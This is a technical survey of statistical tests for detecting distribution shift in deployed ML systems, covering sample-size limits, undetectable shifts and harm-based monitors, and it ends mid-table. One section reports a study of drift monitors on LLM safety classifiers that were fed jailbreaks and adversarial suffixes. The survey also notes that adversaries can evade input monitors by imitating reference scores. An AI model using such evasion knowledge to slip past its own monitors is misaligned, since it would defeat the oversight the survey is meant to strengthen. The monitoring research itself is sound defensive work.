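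Some tests check every possible tail at once. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Phi-Divergences* (Jager and Wellner, 2007) studies a family of tests that includes a version of the Anderson–Darling test, which divides the gap at each point by its expected scatter and takes the largest result. Because its threshold has to allow for the whole search, such a test needs more inputs than a count in one correctly chosen tail.

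No test avoids this trade-off entirely. In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) proved that the power of any goodness-of-fit test is nearly flat across possible shifts, except in a limited number of directions. Choosing a test fixes those directions in advance, even if the engineer doesn't intend it to.

### Comparison with the certificate's margin

If an authority would accept a failure rate of 0.2% from the landing aid, the margin above the certified rate is 0.1 percentage points. The failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance, so to rule out a breach from input data alone, the monitor must detect a new source that makes up 0.1% of images. With 100 landings a day and one image per landing, the KS test would need about 160 years to reach the 5.9 million images in the table, and the tail count would need about 130 days.

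After ten days, the monitor has 1,000 images, and the KS bound guarantees 90% power only if at least 7.7% of images come from outside the certified context. If the landing aid failed on all of those out-of-context images, its overall failure rate would be 78 times the certified rate.

Harmful shifts are harder to detect under stricter certificates. If the certified failure rate were 10⁻⁹ per input, even an ideal test would need more than two billion inputs to detect a new source that could double it. By then, the source would probably have caused two or three failures. Input monitoring can still give early warning of larger shifts, most of which are less harmful than this worst case.

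### Many categories and the birthday problem

A monitor can also sort inputs into *k* categories, for example by dividing the range of scores into bins that are equally likely under the reference distribution. It then needs on the order of √k/ε² inputs to detect any distribution at a total variation distance of at least ε from uniform. This can be far fewer inputs than there are categories.

Paninski reached this result in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* by counting coincidences, which are inputs that fall into the same category. In the related birthday problem, 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 days. Shared birthdays are least likely when every day is equally common, so any departure from uniformity makes them more likely.

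If category *i* has probability p_i, two independent inputs match with probability

Σp_i² = 1/k + Σ(p_i − 1/k)².

At a distance of ε, the absolute differences |p_i − 1/k| add up to 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the differences are the same size, 2ε/k, which gives 4ε²/k. The probability of a match is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

A batch of *m* inputs contains about m²/2 pairs. Under a uniform distribution, the expected number of matches is m²/(2k), with a standard deviation of about m/√(2k). The shift adds at least 2ε²m²/k matches. For this increase to exceed the random variation, *m* must be larger than √k/ε², up to a constant factor.

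With k = 10,000 categories and 2,000 inputs, a uniform distribution produces about 200 matching pairs, give or take 14, while a distribution at distance ε = 25% from uniform produces at least 250 on average. The monitor can detect this shift even though at least 8,000 categories are empty. It can't identify which categories have become more common, because estimating the whole distribution takes on the order of k/ε² inputs.

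Paninski also proved that no other test can do substantially better. The proof pairs up the categories and makes one in each pair slightly more common and the other slightly rarer, chosen by a coin flip. Because the coin is equally likely to favour either category, only pairs that receive more than one input provide evidence of a shift. In the example above, Paninski's bound implies that for any test with a 5% false-alarm rate and only 100 inputs, there is at least one of these shifts that the test detects no more than 18% of the time.

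Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, worked out how the number of inputs depends on the error rates. If both the false-alarm rate and the probability of a miss may be at most η, the number needed is on the order of

[√(k ln(1/η)) + ln(1/η)] / ε².

With many categories, reducing both error rates from 10% to one in a million takes about 2.4 times as many inputs. The usual approach, repeating a weaker test and combining the results, would take about six times as many.

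The test measures the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. This distance is reliably a little smaller under the uniform distribution than under a shifted one, so a well-chosen threshold can separate the two even with few inputs. Earlier researchers had assumed that this could not work with so few inputs, because most categories are empty and the measured distance is very large even when nothing has changed.

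### Rare categories in the reference

Real reference distributions are rarely uniform over natural categories such as airports or weather types. A chi-square test has trouble with very rare categories because it divides by each category's expected count. If a category has an expected count of 0.001, a single input in it adds about 1,000 to the statistic. The threshold must be high enough to allow for such jumps, so the test can miss changes in other categories.

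*Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) recommends a modified statistic. For each category with observed count X and expected count E, it computes (X − E)² − X, then divides by the category's probability or 1/k, whichever is larger, where k is the number of categories. Before the division, one input in a rare category contributes almost nothing and two contribute about 2, so in rare categories the statistic effectively counts inputs that fall in the same category. Engineers can find its threshold by simulating batches from the reference distribution.

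Some reference distributions are much easier to monitor than others. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, explain that if nearly all inputs fall into *s* categories, the difficulty is about the same as with *s* categories in total, even if the full list is infinite. Tests that use this compare frequencies among the common categories and separately count the inputs that fall outside them, much like the count in the top 0.1% of scores. A monitor for a landing aid tested at 20 airports could therefore detect a new airport quickly, if it can recognise airports.

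### Shifts that no test can detect

A continuous score has no natural categories, and without further assumptions, a shift of a fixed size can be undetectable. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example with a single observation. Suppose the transformed score is uniform between 0 and 1 in the reference, and a new context makes it uniform on either the lower half or the upper half of that range. Both shifted distributions have a total variation distance of 50% from the reference. But their average is exactly the reference distribution, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can't have more than 5% power against both.

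More observations would solve that case, but a finer pattern brings the problem back. We could divide the interval into a billion equal cells and flip a coin for each one to decide whether all its probability goes to the left half or the right half. The resulting density jumps between 0 and 2, and its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is again 50%.

As in Paninski's proof, a cell provides information about the coin flip only if it contains at least two values. In a batch of 1,000, the probability that any two values share a cell is about 0.05%. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has power of at most 5.05%, averaged over the coin flips. A larger batch doesn't help in general, because even finer ripples can keep the power this low.

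More generally, without assumptions about the new distribution, no test has useful power against every distribution at a fixed total variation distance. Balakrishnan and Wasserman attribute this result to LeCam (1973) and Barron (1989). *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) corrects a flaw in the usual statement of LeCam's classical theorem on which hypotheses a test can separate.

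Knowing a shift's pattern in advance can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to detect it. The 2020 paper also considers the density 1 + sin(2πjx), which has *j* smooth ripples and a total variation distance of 1/π, or 32%, for every *j*. Its KS distance is only 1/(πj), so by the formula above, a KS test needs at most about 5,800 inputs for 10 ripples and 580,000 for 100. An engineer who knew the number of ripples could detect either pattern with fewer than 20 inputs by averaging sin(2πjx) over the data.

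Natural changes in brightness or weather are unlikely to produce fine ripples in the score distribution, but software updates can. If an update rounds the transformed scores to three decimal places, the total variation distance from the old continuous distribution is 100%, while the KS distance is about 0.0005. Someone who thought to count repeated values would detect the change almost immediately.

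### Detection rates for smooth distributions

Assuming that densities are smooth rules out fine ripples. A common smoothness assumption is that the density is *Lipschitz*, meaning its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. The density then can't change much within a narrow bin, so bins about ε wide capture most of a shift of size ε.

By the coincidence argument, a monitor with *k* bins needs about √k/ε² inputs. With *d* scores per input, it needs about (1/ε)^d bins, and so (1/ε)^((4+d)/2) inputs, up to a constant factor. For one score, the smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/5) as the number of inputs *m* grows, which Balakrishnan and Wasserman report as the best possible rate when the reference is uniform. Detecting a tenfold smaller shift takes about 316 times as many inputs, compared with 100 times in the contamination example, because the rate must hold even for the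 smooth shifts that are hardest to detect.

Chhor and Carpentier (2021), in *Local Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Hölder-Continuous Densities*, state the corresponding rate for other degrees of smoothness. If *r* measures how smooth the density is, with r = 1 for the Lipschitz case, the smallest detectable distance from a uniform reference is on the order of

m^(−2r/(4r+d)).

For very smooth densities, the smallest detectable shift shrinks at a rate approaching 1/√m, the same rate as for the KS test in the contamination example. For r = 1, the sample size needed to detect a given shift rises steeply with the number of scores.

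| Number of scores | Increase in inputs needed to halve the smallest detectable distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times |
| 4 | 16 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 64 | 17 billion times |

Bin width also affects detection, because wide bins average out narrow peaks and narrow bins contain too few inputs. Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, showed that error probabilities can fall exponentially with the sample size if the number of bins that matter grows no faster than the sample size. If it grows faster, no test achieves this for every shift of a fixed size.

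The ideal bin width depends on the size of the shift, which is usually unknown in advance. *As Easy as ABC* (2021) proposes a sequential test for Lipschitz densities that counts coincidences and adapts its bins as data arrive. The test can therefore detect a large shift from fewer inputs than a small shift would require.

### Kernel tests in many dimensions

Kernel tests such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compare pairs of inputs and need no bins, can also become less sensitive as dimensions are added. The error in estimating the MMD doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the MMD between the two distributions can shrink until it is too small to distinguish from that error.

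Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this with simulations in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. In one experiment, both samples came from bell curves with variance 1 in every dimension, and their means differed by 1 in the first dimension only. Adding more dimensions of pure noise didn't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so each input still carried as much evidence of the shift, but the power of the MMD test fell steadily for every kernel width they tried.

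In many dimensions, an MMD test with a wide kernel behaves much like a comparison of the two sample means across all dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, such a test needs about 100 inputs per sample to detect this shift with 90% power in 100 dimensions, and about 850 in 10,000 dimensions. A test on the first dimension alone needs about 17, regardless of the total number of dimensions.

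The researchers argue that earlier experiments were misleading because they shifted the mean in every dimension. The total evidence then grows with the number of dimensions, which makes the shift easier to detect. Real shifts can affect nearly every pixel in an image, as fog does, or only a few, as a damaged runway marking does.

The sample size also affects which kinds of change an MMD test can detect. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, analysed this for data with *p* dimensions. If the sample grows more slowly than √p, the test detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If it grows faster than √p but more slowly than p^(3/2), the test can also detect changes in how the variance is distributed and in the correlations between dimensions. Detecting changes in finer features, such as skewness, requires still more data.

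For an embedding with 1,024 features, √p is 32 and p^(3/2) is about 33,000. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but they suggest that an MMD test on 1,000 images would mostly detect changes in means, variances and correlations. The test would probably miss a shift that splits one feature's values into two clusters without changing their mean or variance. Reducing each input to one well-chosen score makes such a change much easier to detect, but only if the score depends on that feature.

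### Four safety classifiers for language models

These results describe ideal conditions. Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, first published in June 2026 and later revised, measures what a simple monitor can detect in practice. It covers four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt to a language model is unsafe. Two of them, which the study calls DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 86 million parameters. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 billion and 9 billion.

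Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a mixed form of English spoken in Singapore
- long conversations containing harmful requests
- known *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards
- harmful prompts with machine-generated suffixes

The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores in the stream with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold from the highest KS values in 50 streams without a shift. The 800 runs covered four classifiers, five shifts and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination.

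#### Detection and delay

A run counted as a success only if the monitor alarmed after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so all 106 failures were false alarms. The monitor alarmed before the shift in 68 runs and on the matching stream in 45, with 7 runs counted in both groups. False-alarm rates on the matching streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

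With a window of 100, successful detections came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift began, when about 40% of the scores in the window were from the new source. The delay varied with the classifier. Averaged over both window sizes, paraphrased prompts took 28 steps to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A monitor tuned on one classifier may therefore be too slow on another.

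In a smaller experiment, an MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, detected the shift in all 120 streams. High dimension didn't matter much there because the test compared windows containing only shifted prompts with windows of harmless ones, which is a very large shift.

#### The smallest detectable share

In a separate simulation, Leong mixed a constant share of shifted scores into streams of 5,000 scores each. The table gives the smallest share that each method detected in at least 80% of streams, and the average delay at that share. An *EWMA*, or exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent scores more weight than old ones.

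| Method | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on a window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

When 12% of scores were shifted, the KS monitor detected only 55% of the shifts. At that share, its window of 100 scores contains about 12 shifted ones, and each is discarded after 100 steps. CUSUM adds up evidence over time, so it can use all of them. CUSUM and EWMA may be able to detect shares below 4%, the lowest in the simulation. But 4% is 40 times the 0.1-point margin in the landing-aid example.

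A larger reference sample helped the KS monitor too. In another experiment with DeBERTa, the shifted share rose to 30% over 50 steps. Increasing the reference from 100 to 500 scores lowered the alarm threshold from 0.292 to 0.187, and the monitor detected the shift in all 30 streams instead of 13. An earlier version of the study reported that a betting test had an advantage at low shares, but the advantage disappeared when both methods used the same reference.

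#### Mixed harmless traffic

The thresholds in these experiments came from harmless prompts in a single dataset. Leong also tested the DeBERTa monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative mix of prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

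CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not explain the difference and does not claim that CUSUM is robust to mixed traffic, so CUSUM's 4% detection limit applies only to the uniform traffic in the simulation.

#### Limitations

Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless. The study therefore measures how quickly a monitor detects a large artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Even a classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would set off the alarm.

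Some of the shifted data were flawed. Leong used a model to paraphrase harmful prompts, and about 14% to 20% of a sample of its outputs were refusals. The software also cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long conversations, so in those the monitor detected only the harmless text around it.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to check them. A threshold based on 50 streams is also imprecise. The simulation of small shares used artificial scores modelled on one classifier and one kind of shift, with only 20 shifted streams for each share. Each method also started at the moment of the shift, so the simulation didn't test the effect of a long period without a shift beforehand.

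### What silence establishes

These results don't protect against deliberate imitation, because an adversary can defeat such tests at any sample size by choosing inputs whose scores resemble the reference scores. Even without an adversary, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system is still in its certified context, though an operator can calculate how weak that evidence is.

The inequality behind the KS threshold also gives a *confidence band*. For *m* independent inputs, the true cumulative distribution function of the current scores lies within √(ln(40)/(2m)) of the observed one everywhere, with probability at least 95%. With 1,000 landings, the band extends 4.3 percentage points above and below the observed curve. If the KS statistic is 0.02, well below the alarm threshold, the true KS distance from the reference could still be as large as 0.063.

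A new source whose images all score above the reference could therefore make up 6.3% of the traffic. If the landing aid failed on all of them, the failure rate would be about 6.4%, or 64 times the certified rate. If the monitor estimates the reference from 5,000 calibration scores, it also needs a band for the reference, and the upper limit on the KS distance rises to about 9%.

An operator who knows only that the monitor raised no alarm can rule out even less. With 1,000 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the KS statistic could have been anything up to 0.043. A shift with a KS distance above 0.086 would have triggered an alarm at least 95% of the time, but this isn't guaranteed for smaller shifts.

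More data narrows the band, but the band still applies only to the score, not to the inputs. Narrowing it to one tenth of a percentage point on each side takes about 1.8 million inputs. Even then, a small KS distance between the scores doesn't imply a small total variation distance, as the ripples show, so the band alone doesn't limit the failure rate.

The absence of an alarm is more informative when the monitor is looking for a specific event it can recognise. Suppose an engineer decides in advance to look for snow on the runway, and none of 3,000 independent images shows any. Then, with 95% confidence, snow appears in less than 0.1% of current landings, whereas the KS band for the same images extends 2.5 percentage points each way. But the count does not cover conditions that nobody thought to look for.

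## Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

A certificate limits failures, but the tests described so far compare distributions, so the operator can't tell from an alarm whether the system has become less safe. Suppose a camera update makes every landing image slightly brighter. The brightness scores move by a KS distance of 1%, but the landing aid works exactly as well as before, so nobody needs to act. A KS test will still usually detect the shift from 59,000 images, and will almost certainly detect it from a much larger batch.

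A system can also become dangerous while the distribution of its inputs stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from data such as age. If a new microbial strain is especially severe in children, the model underestimates their risk, even though the mix of ages in the hospital hasn't changed. Because this kind of change, called a concept shift, leaves the input distribution as it was, a monitor that tests only the inputs and has a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of detecting it, even if the failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 100%.

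### The dispute over out-of-distribution detection

Many monitors perform *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether a single input comes from the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead reject inputs on which the system is wrong. They used two networks and three collections of small images, each paired with nine kinds of shifted images, for a total of 54 test cases. In each case they simulated a perfect detector that always correctly identified whether an image was ordinary or shifted.

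In the easiest tests, the shifted images came from classes the network had never learned, so it was certain to misclassify them. Even in most of these tests, a perfect detector of shifted images missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified ordinary images. The detector missed a larger share when the shifted images were blurred, brightened or adversarial, and it rejected many altered images that the network classified correctly. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the monitors ranked differently at detecting shifted images than at detecting errors.

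The missed errors matter less if the monitor only has to check whether the certificate still applies, rather than catch every mistake, because the certified failure rate already includes errors on ordinary inputs. The rejected correct answers are a real problem, because each one may lead to an unnecessary go-around.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make a similar argument about controllers. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted a run as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. Under many of the new settings, the cart moved in ways that would have been very unlikely in the training environment, yet the controller kept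 the pole up. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and some pole lengths did more harm.

Lin and colleagues' own monitor predicts a vehicle's path and raises an alarm if that path breaks a safety rule. It adds a range of uncertainty to each prediction, which it widens after a miss (when the outcome falls outside the range) and narrows slightly after a success. Over time, the share of misses approaches a chosen target, however the inputs change. With a typical setting (a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01), the share is guaranteed to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1 point after 10,000. Misses can still cluster, possibly when accurate predictions matter most. The method also needs to observe the outcomes, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the vehicle's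 state.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the detectors themselves. Most of them use a classifier's confidence or features, and a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks can classify its images without learning how cats differ from dogs. When Li and colleagues used such a network's features to detect dogs, the detector rated a dog as more unusual than an ordinary image only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, confidence-based thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of the shifted ones on average. Detectors also wrongly flagged some ordinary photographs containing several objects, because the classifiers had low confidence in any single label.

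These results concern power, since a conformal p-value keeps its false-alarm rate with any score. A score that is nearly useless for one image can still detect a shift in a batch. At 54%, the transformed scores of dogs average about 0.54 instead of 0.5, and a one-sided test of that average with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a batch of about 520 dogs 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues also warn that detection can conflict with robustness. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images improved its detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. For noisy images, or images from another hospital, they would often prefer a model that stays accurate despite the change to one that flags it.

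The main argument for input tests is that the correct answers often arrive too late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and learns of a loan default months after granting the loan. Engineers therefore track changes in the inputs, although these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Input tests can also give a warning before anything fails. A monitor that counts errors can't raise an alarm until the landing aid has given some aircraft a wrong position, whereas fog is visible in the first image.

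The proposal by Guérin and colleagues is compatible with this. They want engineers to test monitors on labelled data before deployment and evaluate them by the errors they catch. The monitor can still run on inputs alone.

### Allowing a margin

The simplest way to ignore trivial changes is to make the null hypothesis that the KS distance is at most some margin, such as 2%, rather than zero. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the KS statistic exceeds the margin plus the usual threshold, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). Only random scatter can make the observed distance exceed the true one, so the false-alarm rate is still at most α. The camera update, with its distance of 1%, would no longer cause frequent alarms, whatever the batch size.

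The margin also makes shifts larger than the margin harder to detect. Detecting a KS distance of 3% with 90% power takes up to 6,600 images without a margin and up to 59,000 with a margin of 2%, because only the 1% beyond the margin counts as evidence.

The cost can be higher when the monitor sorts inputs into *k* categories and measures total variation distance. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, studied how many inputs a test needs to tell distributions within a distance ε₁ of the reference from those at least ε₂ away. Up to constant factors and one factor of log k, the answer is

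√k/ε₂² + k × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

With no tolerance (ε₁ = 0), only the first term remains, and the number of samples needed grows with √k, as in the coincidence test. If ε₂ is fixed and ε₁ is half of it, the number grows with k/log k. Ignoring constants, that is about 11 times as many samples as with no tolerance for 10,000 categories, and about 72 times as many for a million.

Counting how often two inputs match doesn't distinguish a small concentrated shift from a large diffuse one. Take 10,000 equally likely categories, so that two inputs match with probability 1/10,000. If a single category gains one percentage point, the distance from the original distribution is only about 1%, but the probability of a match doubles. A shift with a distance of 25%, spread evenly over all categories, raises that probability by only a quarter. A test for any change at all can raise an alarm in both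 cases, because any excess of matches is evidence of a change. A tolerant test has to accept the first shift and reject the second, so it has to measure how the probabilities changed, which is closer to learning the whole distribution.

Canonne and colleagues reduce the problem with a statistic that gives less weight to categories with large counts or large differences from the reference. It tolerates distances up to the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4) without needing more samples. For k = 10,000 categories and ε₂ = 25%, this limit is on the order of 1%, compared with 0.25% for the previously known tolerance.

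Statisticians have long objected to null hypotheses of exact equality, because nobody knows a reference distribution perfectly. A test can instead allow any shift within a set distance of the reference, but distance is a poor measure of harm because the failure rate can rise by the full distance. For example, a test with a 2% margin could accept a new kind of runway that raises a landing aid's failure rate from the certified 0.1% to 2.1%.

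### Requiring evidence of a match

An *equivalence test* reverses the hypotheses, so the monitor can declare a match only after rejecting the null hypothesis that the distance is at least as large as the margin. For a KS distance, this requires the statistic plus √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) to be below the margin. The test therefore controls the probability of falsely declaring safety.

With a margin of 5% and α = 5%, the landing aid needs at least 738 images to pass, even if they fit the reference perfectly. In practice, random scatter raises the statistic, so it needs about 2,700 images, or 27 days of landings, for a 90% chance of passing when the context matches. Until it passes, the operator has to treat the context as unconfirmed. This is more cautious than ordinary testing, which raises no alarm when there is too little data. Like any test of input scores, this test can't detect a concept shift.

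### Measuring the error rate

Another option is to test for harm directly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis that the system's average loss in deployment is at most its average loss in testing plus a tolerance. The loss might be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The method requires the loss to have a fixed upper limit, because otherwise a single rare error with a huge loss could dominate the average.

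The monitor first uses labelled test data to compute an upper bound on the original error rate. In operation, it updates a lower bound on the current error rate whenever new labels arrive, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound comes from martingale methods and holds at all times simultaneously. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Labels may arrive late, and the input distribution may keep changing, but the data must be independent.

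The tests separated harmful from harmless changes on two sets of altered images. For handwritten digits, the researchers allowed the error rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points. Of blur, displacement and added zigzag lines, only displacement consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it looks the least harmful. For small photographs, the system gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the researchers allowed the share of sets containing the correct label to fall by up to 5 percentage points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

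Conformal martingales didn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, even when their score used the true labels. In one simulation, the share of one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which was harmless. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved much the same in both because they test for changes in the data, whether or not errors have increased.

When the distribution drifts, the guarantee applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose a system makes no errors on 10,000 inputs and then errs on 10% of new ones. The average takes another 10,000 inputs to reach 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every input, much like the restarted martingales for streams. However, this remedy guarantees only the average time until a false alarm.

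### Predicting errors when labels are missing

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The predictions can be poor, as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose how large an error must be to count as large, and how high the predicted error must be for an input to be flagged. In operation, the monitor tracks only the share of flagged inputs.

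Their null hypothesis is that the average share of large errors has not risen by more than a tolerance. The proof assumes that flagged inputs with small errors are no more common in operation than in the labelled data. Suppose the second model flagged 10% of the labelled inputs, and 2% of all labelled inputs were flagged despite having small errors. If it now flags 25% of inputs, the assumption implies that at most 2% are flagged by mistake, so at least 23% have large errors. With allowances for sampling error, the monitor can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

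In experiments on four tabular datasets, the error predictors explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that used the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the new method and 1,218 for the simpler one.

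Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained each model to predict incomes from one US state's 2014 census data, then applied it to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1% of them. These experiments used a more sensitive version of the test, which counts only large errors that the second model flags.

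If a shift brings in many inputs that look difficult but cause no errors, the assumption fails and the monitor can raise false alarms. Under a pure concept shift, the second model flags the same share of inputs as before, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### Violating a certified bound

How badly a robot fails can often be measured immediately. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, first train a robot with a method that gives an upper bound on how badly it performs, on average, in the training environments. The bound comes from *PAC-Bayes theory*, which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new examples from the same distribution. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%, so it is essentially a certificate, and the monitor checks whether the robot violates it.

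The null hypothesis is that the average cost in the new environments is no higher than in the training environments. Costs must lie between 0 and 1, and the trials must be independent. If the average cost over *n* trials exceeds the certified bound by τ, the p-value is at most exp(−2nτ²), provided the bound holds. In one experiment, a robot arm trained on 500 mugs had a certified failure rate of at most 10%. If it dropped two new objects in a row, τ would be 0.9 and the p-value at most 3.9%. When the researchers switched to bowls, their monitor raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with the real arm.

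Running the test in reverse can establish that the cost is no higher than in training, so the monitor has three possible verdicts: "worse", "not worse" and "unknown". One version limits the probability of each wrong verdict separately, so an operator of a safety-critical robot can accept many false alarms to keep a low chance of wrongly declaring an environment safe.

Farid and colleagues compared the cost-based monitor with two detectors based on the network's outputs, using a simulated drone that avoids obstacles. In one new arrangement of obstacles, the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training, but the output-based detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of batches, while the cost-based monitor flagged 0.1%. In a test with a real drone, a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's depth images contain no information about wind, so no test of those images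 could have detected it, but the cost-based monitor raised an alarm at full strength. When the gaps between obstacles were narrowed, ten trials were too few to raise an alarm (the p-value bound was 0.19).

The monitor can count costs only after the robot has incurred them, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. Their p-value bound is also loose when failures are rare. If the landing aid's failure rate rose from a certified 0.1% to 1.1%, the bound would typically reach 5% only after about 15,000 landings, including about 165 failures. Counting failures directly, as the earlier test did with extreme scores, would take only 354 landings.

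### Testing whether a decision is still good enough

Some systems produce a plan that stays in place for years, such as a division of a city into police zones. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes RADAR, which tests whether such a plan is still close to the best one available. The null hypothesis is that the *optimality gap*, the difference in expected cost between the old plan and the best plan for current conditions, is within a tolerance.

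The method assumes that we know the form of the cost function but not the planner's priorities, such as the relative importance of response times and workload. It first infers the priorities under which the old plan would have been best for the old data. It then finds the best plan for one half of the new data and uses the other half to measure how much that plan would lower the cost. Using separate halves prevents the new plan from looking better merely because it fits random features of the data.

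The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the priorities can be inferred well enough from the old plan. If two sets of priorities explain the plan equally well but the gap is acceptable under only one of them, more data from the new context can't determine whether it is acceptable. The gap may also differ from the real loss if the assumed cost function is wrong.

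One experiment divided shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, using product images to represent demand. The harmless shift changed the products within each group but kept each group's share the same. The harmful shift made a different allocation better while barely changing the cost of the current one. The table gives the fraction of 50 trials that raised an alarm, with each shift near full strength and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

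| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the images | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Rise in the cost of the current plan | 6% | 4% |

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard change detector raised an alarm at every monitoring time. RADAR, with a tolerance of 20%, first raised one in June 2016, and the plan the city adopted in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43%. The result is plausible, but it comes from one city's history, and nobody knows when the old plan stopped being good enough. The researchers also leave correction for repeated testing to future work.

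RADAR assesses a system's optimality gap, which can be zero even when the system's safety certificate no longer holds. For example, if fog doubles the failure rate of every available landing aid, the current one may still be the best choice.

### Adapting to mild shifts

The WATCH method of Prinster and colleagues adapts to a mild covariate shift instead of raising an alarm. It does this by giving more weight to calibration scores from inputs that have become more common, in proportion to the increase, whereas an ordinary conformal p-value weights all calibration scores equally. Each score is the size of the system's prediction error, so WATCH needs labels.

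In the airline example, distant images became 2.7 times as common, so their calibration scores would have a weight of 2.7, and those of near images a weight of 0.15. With these weights, errors typical of distant images no longer look unusual, so the change in the mix doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. The monitor combines the weighted p-values in a test martingale.

A second martingale uses only the inputs and unweighted p-values. When it detects a change, WATCH starts adapting the weights. Comparing the two martingales also helps identify the cause of an alarm.

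| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
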